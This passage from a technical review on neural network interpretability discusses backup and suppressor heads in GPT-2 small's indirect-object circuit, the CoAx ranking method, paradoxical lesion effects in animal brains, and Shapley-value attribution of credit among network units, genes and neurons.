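In a network without feedback, a unit can change its output in response to an ablation only if it comes after the ablated unit, but an always-active backup can be anywhere. In the IOI circuit, the name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0. The backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't respond to their removal, because heads in the same layer don't read each other's output and head 10.0 is in a later layer. If either backup head matters more once the name movers are gone, later layers must be using its unchanged output differently.

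### Conditional Co-Ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the procedure into a ranking method, which they call CoAx. It needs a set of primary units but no right answers, because it measures how far an ablation changes the model's predictions for every possible next word. Let p(i) be the intact model's probability for word i, v(i) the change in that word's logit, and v̄ the average change weighted by p. The size of an ablation's effect is

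Σ p(i) [v(i) − v̄]².

Subtracting v̄ removes any change that raises all logits equally, since such a change leaves the probabilities the same. A head's CoAx score is the size of its effect with the primary heads ablated, minus the size of its effect with them intact, averaged over the prompts.

Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as primary heads and the other 141 heads as candidates. They ablated heads by replacing their outputs with zero, and used four samples of 96 sentences. Each sentence takes 284 runs, two for each candidate plus one with nothing ablated and one with only the name movers ablated. They checked whether the eight documented backups ranked near the top. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

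| Ranking | State of the name movers | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the ablation effect | Ablated | 0.758 |
| Same gradient method | Ablated | 0.779 |
| CoAx | Both, compared | 0.941 |
| Same gradient method | Both, compared | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact network with the damaged one, since a gradient method that makes the same comparison does almost as well as CoAx. Measuring only the damaged network works less well because heads that were already important before the damage stay near the top of the ranking.

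Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, so even an ROC-AUC of 0.941 leaves many false leads. The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking include four of the documented backups, and the top 20 include about six. Ranking by the ratio of the two effect sizes instead of their difference puts all eight in the top 20, but the ratio becomes unstable when a head's original effect is close to zero.

The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage. The 16 closest matches gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40. Removing four unrelated heads along with the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74, compared with removing the name movers alone. When the normalisation scale was fixed at its values in the intact network, the backups kept about 80%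 of their growth and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983, so normalisation doesn't explain the result.

The test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five heads without ablating anything. These heads attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set, against 0.444 for single ablation. A much simpler method, which selects heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, scored 0.955 on this set and 0.93 on the original eight. It finds likely candidates with little computation but doesn't show that they compensate.

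### What the backups contribute

The group ablations show how much a one-at-a-time test misses. The logit difference in the intact model was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together causes a loss of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the single losses. Within each group, the losses almost add, so the interaction is between the groups. Its size is the joint loss minus the loss from removing each group alone (0.28 for the name movers and 0.30 for the eight backups), or 0.72. Removing the backups therefore causes a loss of 0.30 while the name movers work and 1.02 once the name movers are gone.

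Most of this growth appears to come from changed output. With the name movers ablated, freezing the eight backups caused a further loss of 0.57. That leaves 0.45 of the 1.02 for their original output, which contributed 0.30 before. The growth of 0.72 is therefore about 0.57 from changes in what the heads write and 0.15 from the greater importance of their original output. The split is approximate because the two figures come from separate tests, and the freezing applied only at the last token.

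The result is less clear for the heads that CoAx itself selected. Freezing its top eight caused a loss of 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups did, which suggests that these eight do some of the repair. But the average loss from ablating one of them rose only from 0.112 to 0.136, a change about as large as the variation between samples. For the documented backups, it rose from 0.046 to 0.102. CoAx responds to changes in all the predictions, so it can select a head whose importance for this answer hardly grows.

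The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with the results of freezing each head in 11 of 12 combinations of sentence form and primary heads, but the rank correlation across all 12 averaged only 0.123. Gong and colleagues also removed the four main induction heads from eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along with ten heads that CoAx selected. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But CoAx beat every alternative in only four, and greater damage doesn't prove that the selected heads are backups. In the IOI test, one gradient method chose eight heads, none of which was a documented backup. Removing them along with the name movers cut accuracy to 18%, compared with 71% for the real backups.

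### Backups that don't respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the eight documented backups individually, before and after ablating the three name movers.

| Head | Behaviour in the example sentence | Loss, name movers intact | Loss, name movers ablated | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
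| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to Mary and John | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to Mary and John | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and raises its logit | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

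Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly change. Head 9.0 can't respond to the ablation. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 could respond to the loss of the two name movers in layer 9, but they appear to work alongside them instead of replacing them. The gap between their noising and denoising scores showed earlier that their importance depends on the rest of the network, but it evidently doesn't depend on the name movers. Wang and colleagues selected the backups by how strongly they affected the answer after the name movers were ablated, so a head that had been contributing the same amount all along could qualify.

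These results seem to contradict Gong and colleagues, who describe the eight heads as a branch that takes over. Separating the figures by head resolves part of the disagreement. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 supply about four-fifths of the total growth in the table, so the group's average can rise even if three of its members do nothing new. A good ROC-AUC doesn't require every head to change much either, because even a small growth ranks a head above most others if theirs is zero or negative.

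The studies also used different replacement values. Gong and colleagues used zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used each head's output on the same sentence with different names. This probably isn't the main explanation, because CoAx recovered the backups about as well with mean values (0.974) or with outputs from other sentences (0.961). But those outputs came from random positions, so the second test doesn't exactly match Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method.

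The choice of measure could matter more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the difference between the two names' logits, which accounts for less than 1% of each backup's effect by the measure CoAx uses. A head could therefore score highly on CoAx by greatly changing the model's other predictions, while its effect on the choice between Mary and John stayed the same. To separate these explanations, a study would have to report each head's growth on both measures with the same replacement values.

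Pair tests can also reveal a backup that nobody has labelled. On the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small completes a date range, the MLPs in the first four layers had been described mainly as a chain. In a pure chain, every pair would have a negative interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the layer-1 MLP reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating the layer-2 MLP reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This positive interaction indicates that their functions overlap. The MLPs in layers 2 and 3 also overlap, with an interaction of +0.134.

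### How suppressors release their effect

The most important suppressor in the IOI circuit is the negative name mover 10.7. The loss from ablating it is −1.25 with the name movers intact, meaning that ablation helps, and +0.27 once they are removed. This increase of 1.52 is larger than that of any backup in the table.

Head 10.7 attends to a name the model already favours and lowers that name's logit, which harms the answer when the name movers promote Mary. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which such heads attended about equally to both names when they no longer received the name movers' signal. Equal attention would explain why the harm disappears, but not why the head begins to help, which requires it to lower John's logit more than Mary's.

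The three-step procedure finds backups and suppressors together, so interpreting growth requires the losses on both sides of the subtraction.

| Loss with the primary units intact | Loss with them ablated | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Positive | Backup |
| Positive | Larger | Helpful unit that partly overlaps with the primary units |
| Negative | About 0 or positive | Suppressor that acts on the primary units' signal |
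| Positive | About 0 | Unit that needs the primary units |

CoAx could miss a suppressor of this kind because it compares only the sizes of effects. On the logit difference, the effect of head 10.7 shrinks from 1.25 to 0.27 even though its loss grows. The effect of head 11.2 also shrinks in size, from −0.36 to +0.24. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution, which is how much a head's own output favours the right name before any later layer processes it. That ranking picked out head 10.7 and found the backups slightly better than CoAx, with an ROC-AUC of 0.971, but it works only if the researcher knows the right and wrong answers.

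Suppressors may account for about as much of the repair as the backups do. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the model lost 2.52 of direct contribution. The eight backups offset 1.11 of this loss, rising from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads offset 1.16, going from −0.77 to +0.39. The paper doesn't break down this second change by head, but the two negative name movers are among the 133 and are the most likely source.

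Gupta and colleagues measured the contributions of backups and weaker suppression separately in GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters). When they ablated the ten heads that did most to retrieve the right name, the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Heads and MLPs other than suppressors supplied 0.51, weaker suppression supplied 0.32, and normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14.

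Repair was much weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, so its answer became slightly better than before. The 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12, partly because it had less suppression to release (about 0.2 logits when intact, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model). Its backup heads also responded less. So on this task, ablation hides less of a head's importance in the larger model, and the amount of repair in GPT-2 small doesn't reliably predict the amount in larger models.

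### One relation behind both

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair doesn't recruit anything. On their account, some units always respond in proportion to a signal, and ablation merely shows what they do when it is missing. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on judging whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. Instead of switching these neurons off, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). They then measured how much each later unit supported the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

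contribution = own + γλ.

"Own" is the unit's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is its response to the signal. When γ is negative, the unit's response opposes the signal. The table uses invented numbers, with γ = −1 throughout.

| Own contribution | Contribution with the normal signal | Contribution without it | How the unit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Suppressor that begins to help |
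| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Dormant backup |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Helpful unit that becomes more important |

Backups and suppressors can have the same relation to the primary unit and differ only in what else they contribute. Of 81 later units, 68 had a response clearly different from zero, and 52 of those responses were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the halfway points reasonably well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the test could reach fitted the rule, and all seven had a negative response.

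An experiment by Gong and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although they describe the backups as dormant. They reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, and the average loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are nearly equal, whereas a backup that switched on at some threshold would have produced a jump.

The evidence supports a proportional response more strongly than it supports the claim that this response explains all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share with a negative response may differ elsewhere. The response also stops being linear when they push the signal well beyond its normal range. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked, but about 14% of the repair in GPT-2 XL.

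### When ablating more costs less

With backups, ablating more units does more damage than expected. Ablating more units can also do less damage. In the earlier comparison, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage (3.68) than ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit (4.75). Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences don't explain it.

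The other 118 heads help when the circuit is present and do harm when it is absent. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names, so when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, no head carried information about Mary or John, and the model should have had almost no preference between them. When they replaced only the circuit, the other 118 heads still processed the original sentence and pushed the model past neutral towards John, the wrong answer, by about one logit.

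The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor test of whether the circuit is complete. Here, the circuit leaves out something useful, because ablating the other heads while it is intact does damage of 1.44. But removing the circuit does 129% of the damage of removing every head, so a researcher who treated full ablation as the maximum would wrongly conclude that the circuit contains everything the task needs.

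Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which the researcher removes the same units from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two respond alike. Gong and colleagues applied it to the name movers. The table gives the difference between the two responses, so a complete circuit would score 0.

| Circuit | Difference from the full model's response |
|---|---|
| Without the backups | 0.47 |
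| Without the backups, plus 8 random heads | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Without the backups, plus the top 8 from CoAx | 0.24 |
| Without the backups, plus the 8 heads with the largest effects after the name movers' removal | 0.18 |

The last set comes closest to the full model but contains only one documented backup, and freezing that backup had almost no effect (0.03). The set's heads have large effects that happen to bring the total closer. Matching the full model's response to a single removal is therefore weak evidence, and a circuit needs to match it for several different removals.

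### The Sprague effect

Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion restores a function that the first one impaired. The loss with both units ablated, L(i and j), is then smaller than the loss with only the first ablated, L(i). Ablating the IOI circuit and then the other 118 heads meets this definition, although the second ablation restores a neutral answer rather than the correct one.

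The best-known case in animals is the Sprague effect, which James Sprague described in 1966. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain left cats unable to respond to objects in the opposite half of their visual field. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* recounts that the cats partly recovered when Sprague also removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side. Each side of the brain has a superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head. Sprague proposed that the one on the undamaged side had been inhibiting the other.

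Later work changed this explanation. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, chemically inactivating the neurons of the superior colliculus doesn't restore the response if the fibres passing through it are spared. The inhibition comes from another midbrain region, the substantia nigra, whose fibres cross to the other side through the colliculus. Sprague's surgery cut these fibres along with the neurons, which made the colliculus look like the source of the inhibition.

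Fakhar and Hilgetag fully traced a similar effect in their Space Invaders network. Neuron 0 makes the agent do nothing. An input labelled −4 excites this neuron, and an inhibitory connection from the neuron to itself limits its activity.

| Connections ablated | Result |
|---|---|
| Input from −4 | Almost no change |
| Neuron 0's inhibition of itself | The agent stops acting and the score falls sharply |
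| Both | The score recovers |

The self-inhibition matters only while the input excites the neuron. This also explains why ablating all of neuron 0 had almost no effect, even though its self-connection had the largest single-unit effect of any connection. Removing the neuron removes both the excitation and the inhibition.

The visual system also has a backup. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments in which animals that had lost part of the primary visual cortex could again detect spots of light in the affected part of the visual field after a month or two. Damage to the superior colliculus alone caused no lasting loss of detection. Damage to both left the animals completely blind wherever the two affected parts of the visual field overlapped. Unlike the immediate repair in a transformer with fixed weights, this recovery took weeks,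 so the surviving pathways may have changed in the meantime. In animals, a test soon after the first lesion could therefore miss a backup that a later test would find.

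## How to divide overall credit among units that act jointly

Single-unit losses don't work as shares of a network's performance. Adding them up counts a joint contribution once for every unit it needs, and leaves out any contribution that another unit can take over. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for a similar problem in game theory, where players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. The rule adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each player the average amount that player adds to the payoff. For a network, the players are the units and the payoff is performance.

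### Adding the units in every order

In the network of gate G and workers A and B, performance is 1 if G and at least one worker are on, and 0 otherwise. The three units can be switched on in six different orders. In each order, one unit raises performance from 0 to 1 and receives the full point of credit.

| Order of adding | Gain from G | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
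| G, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, G, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, G | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, G, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, G | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The single losses were 1, 0 and 0. The Shapley values give the workers some credit and add up to 1, which is what the network achieves.

For n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(units before i, and i) − v(units before i)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Many orders put the same units before i, so it is usually quicker to sum over backgrounds. If S is the set of other units that are on, the value is

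φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

With three units, the weight is 1/3 when both other units are off, 1/6 for each of the two cases where only one is on, and 1/3 when both are on. Worker A contributes only when G is on and B is off, so its value is 1/6.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(all) − v(none).
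- **Symmetry:** two units that add the same amount to every background have the same value.
- **Null player:** a unit that never changes performance has a value of 0.
- **Additivity:** if a researcher adds two performance measures together, each unit's values on the two measures also add.

The names vary between papers. For example, Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for the property that others call efficiency.

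The Shapley value can also be computed from the interactions. Measured from the empty network, these were +1 for G–A, +1 for G–B and −1 for the triplet. Game theorists call these terms dividends, and the Shapley value splits each one equally among the units involved. G therefore receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each worker receives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

Leaving out the terms for larger groups reduces computation but can make the result wrong. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads for removal by adding each head's own term to half of its pair dividends. In the G–A–B network, this shortcut would give 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2. The study calculated dividends for triplets of heads, but its ranking formula doesn't use them. Its payoff is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the positions that the heads attend to most, not task performance,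 so a head with a low value might still matter for getting the right answer.

### What the pairwise interaction adds

A and B have the same Shapley value, but this doesn't show whether they replace each other or need each other. The pairwise Shapley interaction does. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, define it as

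I(ij) = φ(i and j as one unit) − φ(i with j ablated) − φ(j with i ablated).

For the first term, the researcher always adds or removes the two units together. For the other two, one unit stays off throughout.

| Pair | Pair as one unit | First unit, second ablated | Second unit, first ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G–A | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| G–B | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| A–B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

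The result is the pair's interaction in gains, averaged over the backgrounds. A positive value indicates synergy, and a negative value indicates redundancy. For example, the interaction between A and B is 0 when G is off and −1 when G is on.

The count from the intact network did not show the gate at the pair level, and the count from the empty network did not show the redundancy. The Shapley interaction shows both because it includes both backgrounds.

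The interaction is symmetric, so it doesn't show which unit depends on which. The values used to calculate it are more helpful. Worker A is worth 0 with G ablated and 1/2 with G intact, so A needs G. G is worth 1/2 with A ablated and 1 with A intact, so A helps G but isn't essential. Kaufman and colleagues call an interaction epistatic if one unit contributes only when the other is intact. The difference between G and A appears only because B can replace A. If A were the only worker, the numbers would again fit either unit gating the other.

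### From players to units

In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced the method for networks under the name multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The researcher ablates many combinations of units, scores each damaged network, and averages how much each unit adds to the score. If some combinations are missing, a statistical model can predict their scores. Keinan and colleagues tried the method on a model of the lamprey's swimming circuit and on experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

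Later studies changed the units and the measure of performance. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied the method to individual neurons of deep networks. Dixit et al. (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, calculated a separate value for every part of the output, such as each pixel or token, so each unit has a map of contributions instead of one number. They applied their method to networks of very different sizes, up to Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model with tens of billions of parameters.

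*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the three inputs of a single attention head as the players. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. Each input can come from the clean prompt or the corrupted one, so there are eight combinations, few enough to measure them all. An input counts as absent when it carries the corrupted prompt's activity, so the three inputs' credits add up to the difference between the fully clean and fully corrupted head.

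The same idea connects Shapley values with activation patching. Treat a unit and its bypass as two players. Restoring the unit first gives its denoising score D, and restoring it last gives its noising score N, so

φ(unit) = (N + D) / 2.

Averaging the noising and denoising scores that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small would give name mover 9.9 a value of (0.294 + 2.575)/2 = 1.43 and S-inhibition head 8.6 a value of (1.214 − 0.021)/2 = 0.60. Head 9.9 ranked low under noising and head 8.6 ranked low under denoising, but both get substantial credit from the average. These values don't divide up a single total, because each head has a different bypass.

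### DNA repair in yeast

Kaufman and colleagues applied the analysis to five yeast genes involved in copying damaged DNA. Ultraviolet light can damage DNA and stall the machinery that copies it. The cell then modifies a ring-shaped protein that holds the copying enzyme on the DNA, and an alternative enzyme copies past the damage. The cell needs *RAD18* to modify the ring. *REV3* encodes one of the alternative enzymes. *ELG1*, *RAD24* and *CTF18* encode parts of complexes that may load such rings onto the DNA.

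Performance meant survival after ultraviolet light, compared with unaltered yeast. The five genes can be intact or deleted in 32 combinations. The researchers had measured 21 of these, and a statistical model estimated the other 11. When Kaufman and colleagues tested the model by predicting survival for each measured combination from the others, it explained 79.6% of the variance.

They then calculated the dividends and kept only the largest, which left a compact function. With each gene equal to 1 if intact and 0 if deleted, it is

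survival = *RAD18* × (0.26 *REV3* + 0.17 *RAD24* + 0.12 *ELG1* + 0.20 *REV3* × *RAD24* + 0.15 *REV3* × *ELG1* + 0.10 *RAD24* × *ELG1*).

*RAD18* multiplies every term, so the function equals zero without it. The table shows values calculated from this function, not the contributions that Kaufman and colleagues reported, which they calculated from all 32 combinations.

| Gene | Loss from deleting it alone | Shapley value |
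|---|---|---|
| *RAD18* | 1.00 | 0.425 |
| *REV3* | 0.61 | 0.247 |
| *RAD24* | 0.47 | 0.185 |
| *ELG1* | 0.37 | 0.143 |
| Total | 2.45 | 1.000 |

The value for *REV3* is half of 0.26, plus a third of 0.20 and a third of 0.15, because *RAD18* also belongs to each of these terms. The single losses add up to 2.45 because they include each term once for every gene in it. The two-gene terms total 0.55 and are included twice, and the three-gene terms total 0.45 and are included three times.

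The genes rank in the same order in both columns, so here the Shapley values correct the sizes of the contributions but leave their ranking unchanged. The compact function has only positive terms, so it contains no redundancy. The yeast study is therefore a good example of how to divide credit among genes that need each other, but it doesn't test whether the method can find genes that back each other up.

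The terms are more informative than the shares because they lead to hypotheses that a list of Shapley values could not. With *REV3* deleted, the function still predicts a survival of 0.39, all of it due to *RAD24* and *ELG1*. Kaufman and colleagues inferred that the cell probably has at least one other enzyme that can copy past the damage, and suggested the one encoded by *RAD30*. With both *RAD24* and *ELG1* deleted, *REV3* and *RAD18* still give a survival of 0.26. This suggests either that other complexes can load the ring or that the enzyme partly works without them.

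The simplified, compact function also omits *CTF18*, because the gene's contribution, which Kaufman and colleagues reported as 4%, is spread over many small terms. A gene's absence from the compact function therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the gene is irrelevant.

### Chemical senses in worms

The same paper reanalyses experiments in which Bargmann and Horvitz used a laser to destroy sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The units were eight pairs of neurons, with both neurons of a pair either intact or destroyed. The worms crawled on a plate with an attractive chemical on one side. Their score was the number of times they reached the chemical minus the number of times they reached a control spot on the opposite side.

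Data existed for only 31 of the 256 combinations. The model that predicted the others explained 65–80% of the variance, depending on the chemical, so these results rely much more on prediction than the yeast results do.

The ASE neuron pair had the highest value for all four chemicals studied, which agrees with the original experiments. Because the values for each chemical add up to 1, they can also be compared across tasks. Credit was spread more evenly across the neurons for serotonin than for the other three chemicals. The values for chlorine had a different pattern from those for biotin and cAMP, although Bargmann and Horvitz had thought that worms process all three in much the same way.

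The ASH pair had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms approached the chemicals better without it. Later experiments support this result: they showed that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances.

For serotonin, biotin and cAMP, the interaction between ASE and ASH was negative, meaning that ASE contributes less to the approach when ASH is intact, and ASH reduces the approach more when ASE is intact. Because these neurons work against each other, the negative interaction doesn't suggest redundancy, as it normally would. Kaufman and colleagues predict from this interaction that ASE counteracts avoidance. A simpler explanation is that ASH can reduce the approach only to the extent that something else, mainly ASE, produces it. The experiments scored approach, so testing the prediction would require ablating both pairs and scoring avoidance.

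### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag could measure far more combinations because their network was artificial. It has 19 neurons and 51 connections, and receives a compressed version of the game screen. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. When they fed it noise instead of the screen, it scored 175.

They first ablated every neuron and connection one at a time, running 512 trials of 16 games for each. They then estimated Shapley values by adding the units in 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 different combinations of ablations.

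| Unit | Ablated alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons −1 and −9 | Largest losses of any neurons | Lower than neuron 0's |
| Neuron 0 | Almost no effect | Highest of any neuron |
| Neurons 4 and −5 | Score improves | Not clearly harmful |
| Neuron −4 | No notable effect | Negative |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | Largest loss of any connection | Highest of any connection |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Almost no effect | The only large negative value |

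The two methods give different answers about which neuron matters most and which neurons do harm. Both rank the same connection as most important, but only the Shapley values also identify the connection it counteracts.

The negative value reflects the paradoxical lesion effect in this network, where the input from −4 stops the agent from acting once neuron 0 no longer inhibits itself. For simplicity, suppose the rest of the network is intact and performance is either 1 or 0.

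| Input from −4 | Self-inhibition | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 0 |
| Off | Off | 1 |

Ablating only the input does not change performance. Adding the input before the self-inhibition lowers performance from 1 to 0, while adding it second leaves performance at 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −1/2. The self-inhibition has a value of +1/2, and the two values sum to 0 because the network performs as well with neither as with both.

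Their interaction in gains is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1. In the full network, this pair likewise had the strongest synergy that Fakhar and Hilgetag found. The word "synergy" is misleading here, because one connection only fixes a problem that the other causes.

Cat experiments on the Sprague effect show the same pattern as the game-playing network. In *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain*, Zavaglia and Hilgetag (2016) analysed how cats turn towards objects on their left after lesions or cooling of the parietal cortex and the superior colliculus. The two regions on the right side had the highest positive values, and those on the left had negative values. Regions on the same side were redundant. Matching regions on opposite sides had positive interactions even though the left one in each pair had a negative value, so a positive interaction doesn't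 mean that both units help.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also tested whether another measurement would support the single-unit ranking. They calculated how strongly the neurons' activities correlated with one another, and how much each single ablation changed these correlations. Ablations that changed the correlations more also caused larger losses, but the changes were unrelated to the units' Shapley values. The agreement between changes and losses does not independently confirm the single-unit ranking, because both measures came from the same one-at-a-time ablations and could miss the same effects.

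The study gives stronger evidence that single losses miss something than that the Shapley ranking is right. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out how the two connections produce their effect, which supports their Shapley values. They also attribute neuron 0's high value to its self-inhibition. But ablating the whole neuron removes both the self-inhibition and the input it restrains, so this doesn't fully explain why the neuron ranks first. Since ablating neuron 0 barely affects performance in the intact network, its credit must come from networks that are missing other neurons.

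### Credit from badly damaged networks

A Shapley value gives equal total weight to every size of background. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the background with all the other heads intact would get 1/26 of the weight, or about 4%. Half of the weight would go to backgrounds in which at least 13 of the other 25 heads are off.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question why anyone should care about such cases, since most subsets of a statistical model's input variables predict poorly. They recommend a version of the single loss, which measures how much worse the predictions become without one variable. In their setting, the researcher fits a new model to each subset. An ablated network is not retrained, so the objection applies at least as strongly to units.

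The main reply is that redundancy appears only in damaged networks. In the G–A–B network, all of A's credit comes from the background in which B is off, so a measure that uses only the intact network can't distinguish A from a unit that does nothing. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge the equivalent problem for variables: if one variable duplicates another, its single loss is 0. They consider this correct because the model can do without the variable, but warn that users may conclude it has no influence.

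Some damaged networks also occur in practice. Kaufman and colleagues suggest applying the method to stroke patients, whose lesions often affect several brain regions at once. A mixture-of-experts model normally runs with most of its experts off. *SHAPE* (2026) adapts the Shapley value to the groups of experts that the router actually forms, and uses it to choose which experts to remove. This largely avoids the objection for such models.

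Credit can also be averaged over only some of the orders. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use only orders that add causes before their effects. Restricting the orders gives up the symmetry property, and the result can depend heavily on which orders remain.

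| Orders allowed | G | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Gate before workers | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Workers before gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the order in which units are added can change how credit is divided, even when the restriction seems natural. If a transformer's earlier layers were always added first, a gate in an early layer would get no credit, because opening it has no effect until the later units it controls are added. Researchers who restrict the order therefore need a reason that doesn't depend on the answer they hope to get.

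### Different networks with the same shares

We can't tell from G's Shapley value of 2/3 that it is a gate, because a network whose three units contribute 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 without interacting has the same Shapley values.

| Network | Single losses | Shapley values | Shapley interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and either A or B | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | +1/2, +1/2, −1/2 |
| Separate contributions of 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 0, 0 |
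| Any two of the three units | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Separate contributions of 1/3 each | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The interactions differ between the first and second networks but not between the third and fourth, because each pair's positive and negative interactions cancel when any two units are enough.

The single losses do distinguish the last two networks. When units contribute separately, a unit's single loss equals its Shapley value, so any gap between the two indicates interaction. Both are therefore worth reporting. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that units don't interact, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

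Fakhar and Hilgetag accept that the Shapley value measures how much a unit contributes, not what it computes. They use it to choose which units to study further. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the value can't be used to determine what role a unit plays.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question the efficiency property. They see no reason to expect the importance of interacting variables to add up to the whole. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the concern. The Shapley value divides joint contributions equally by convention, so G and A each get half of what they achieve together. This convention is useful if someone needs shares of a total, but the equal split isn't a fact about the network.

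The size of a share is also hard to interpret. G's value is four times A's, but ablating G from the intact network eliminates all of its performance, while ablating A has no effect. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) raises the same difficulty for training data, where it isn't clear that a data point with twice the value is twice as valuable. For game scores, Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret the values as fractions of the network's performance, so 80 points would be about 24% of the 337. This assumes that the network scores 0 with every unit ablated. If it still scored 150, the values would add up to only 187.

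### What counts as a unit, and what replaces it

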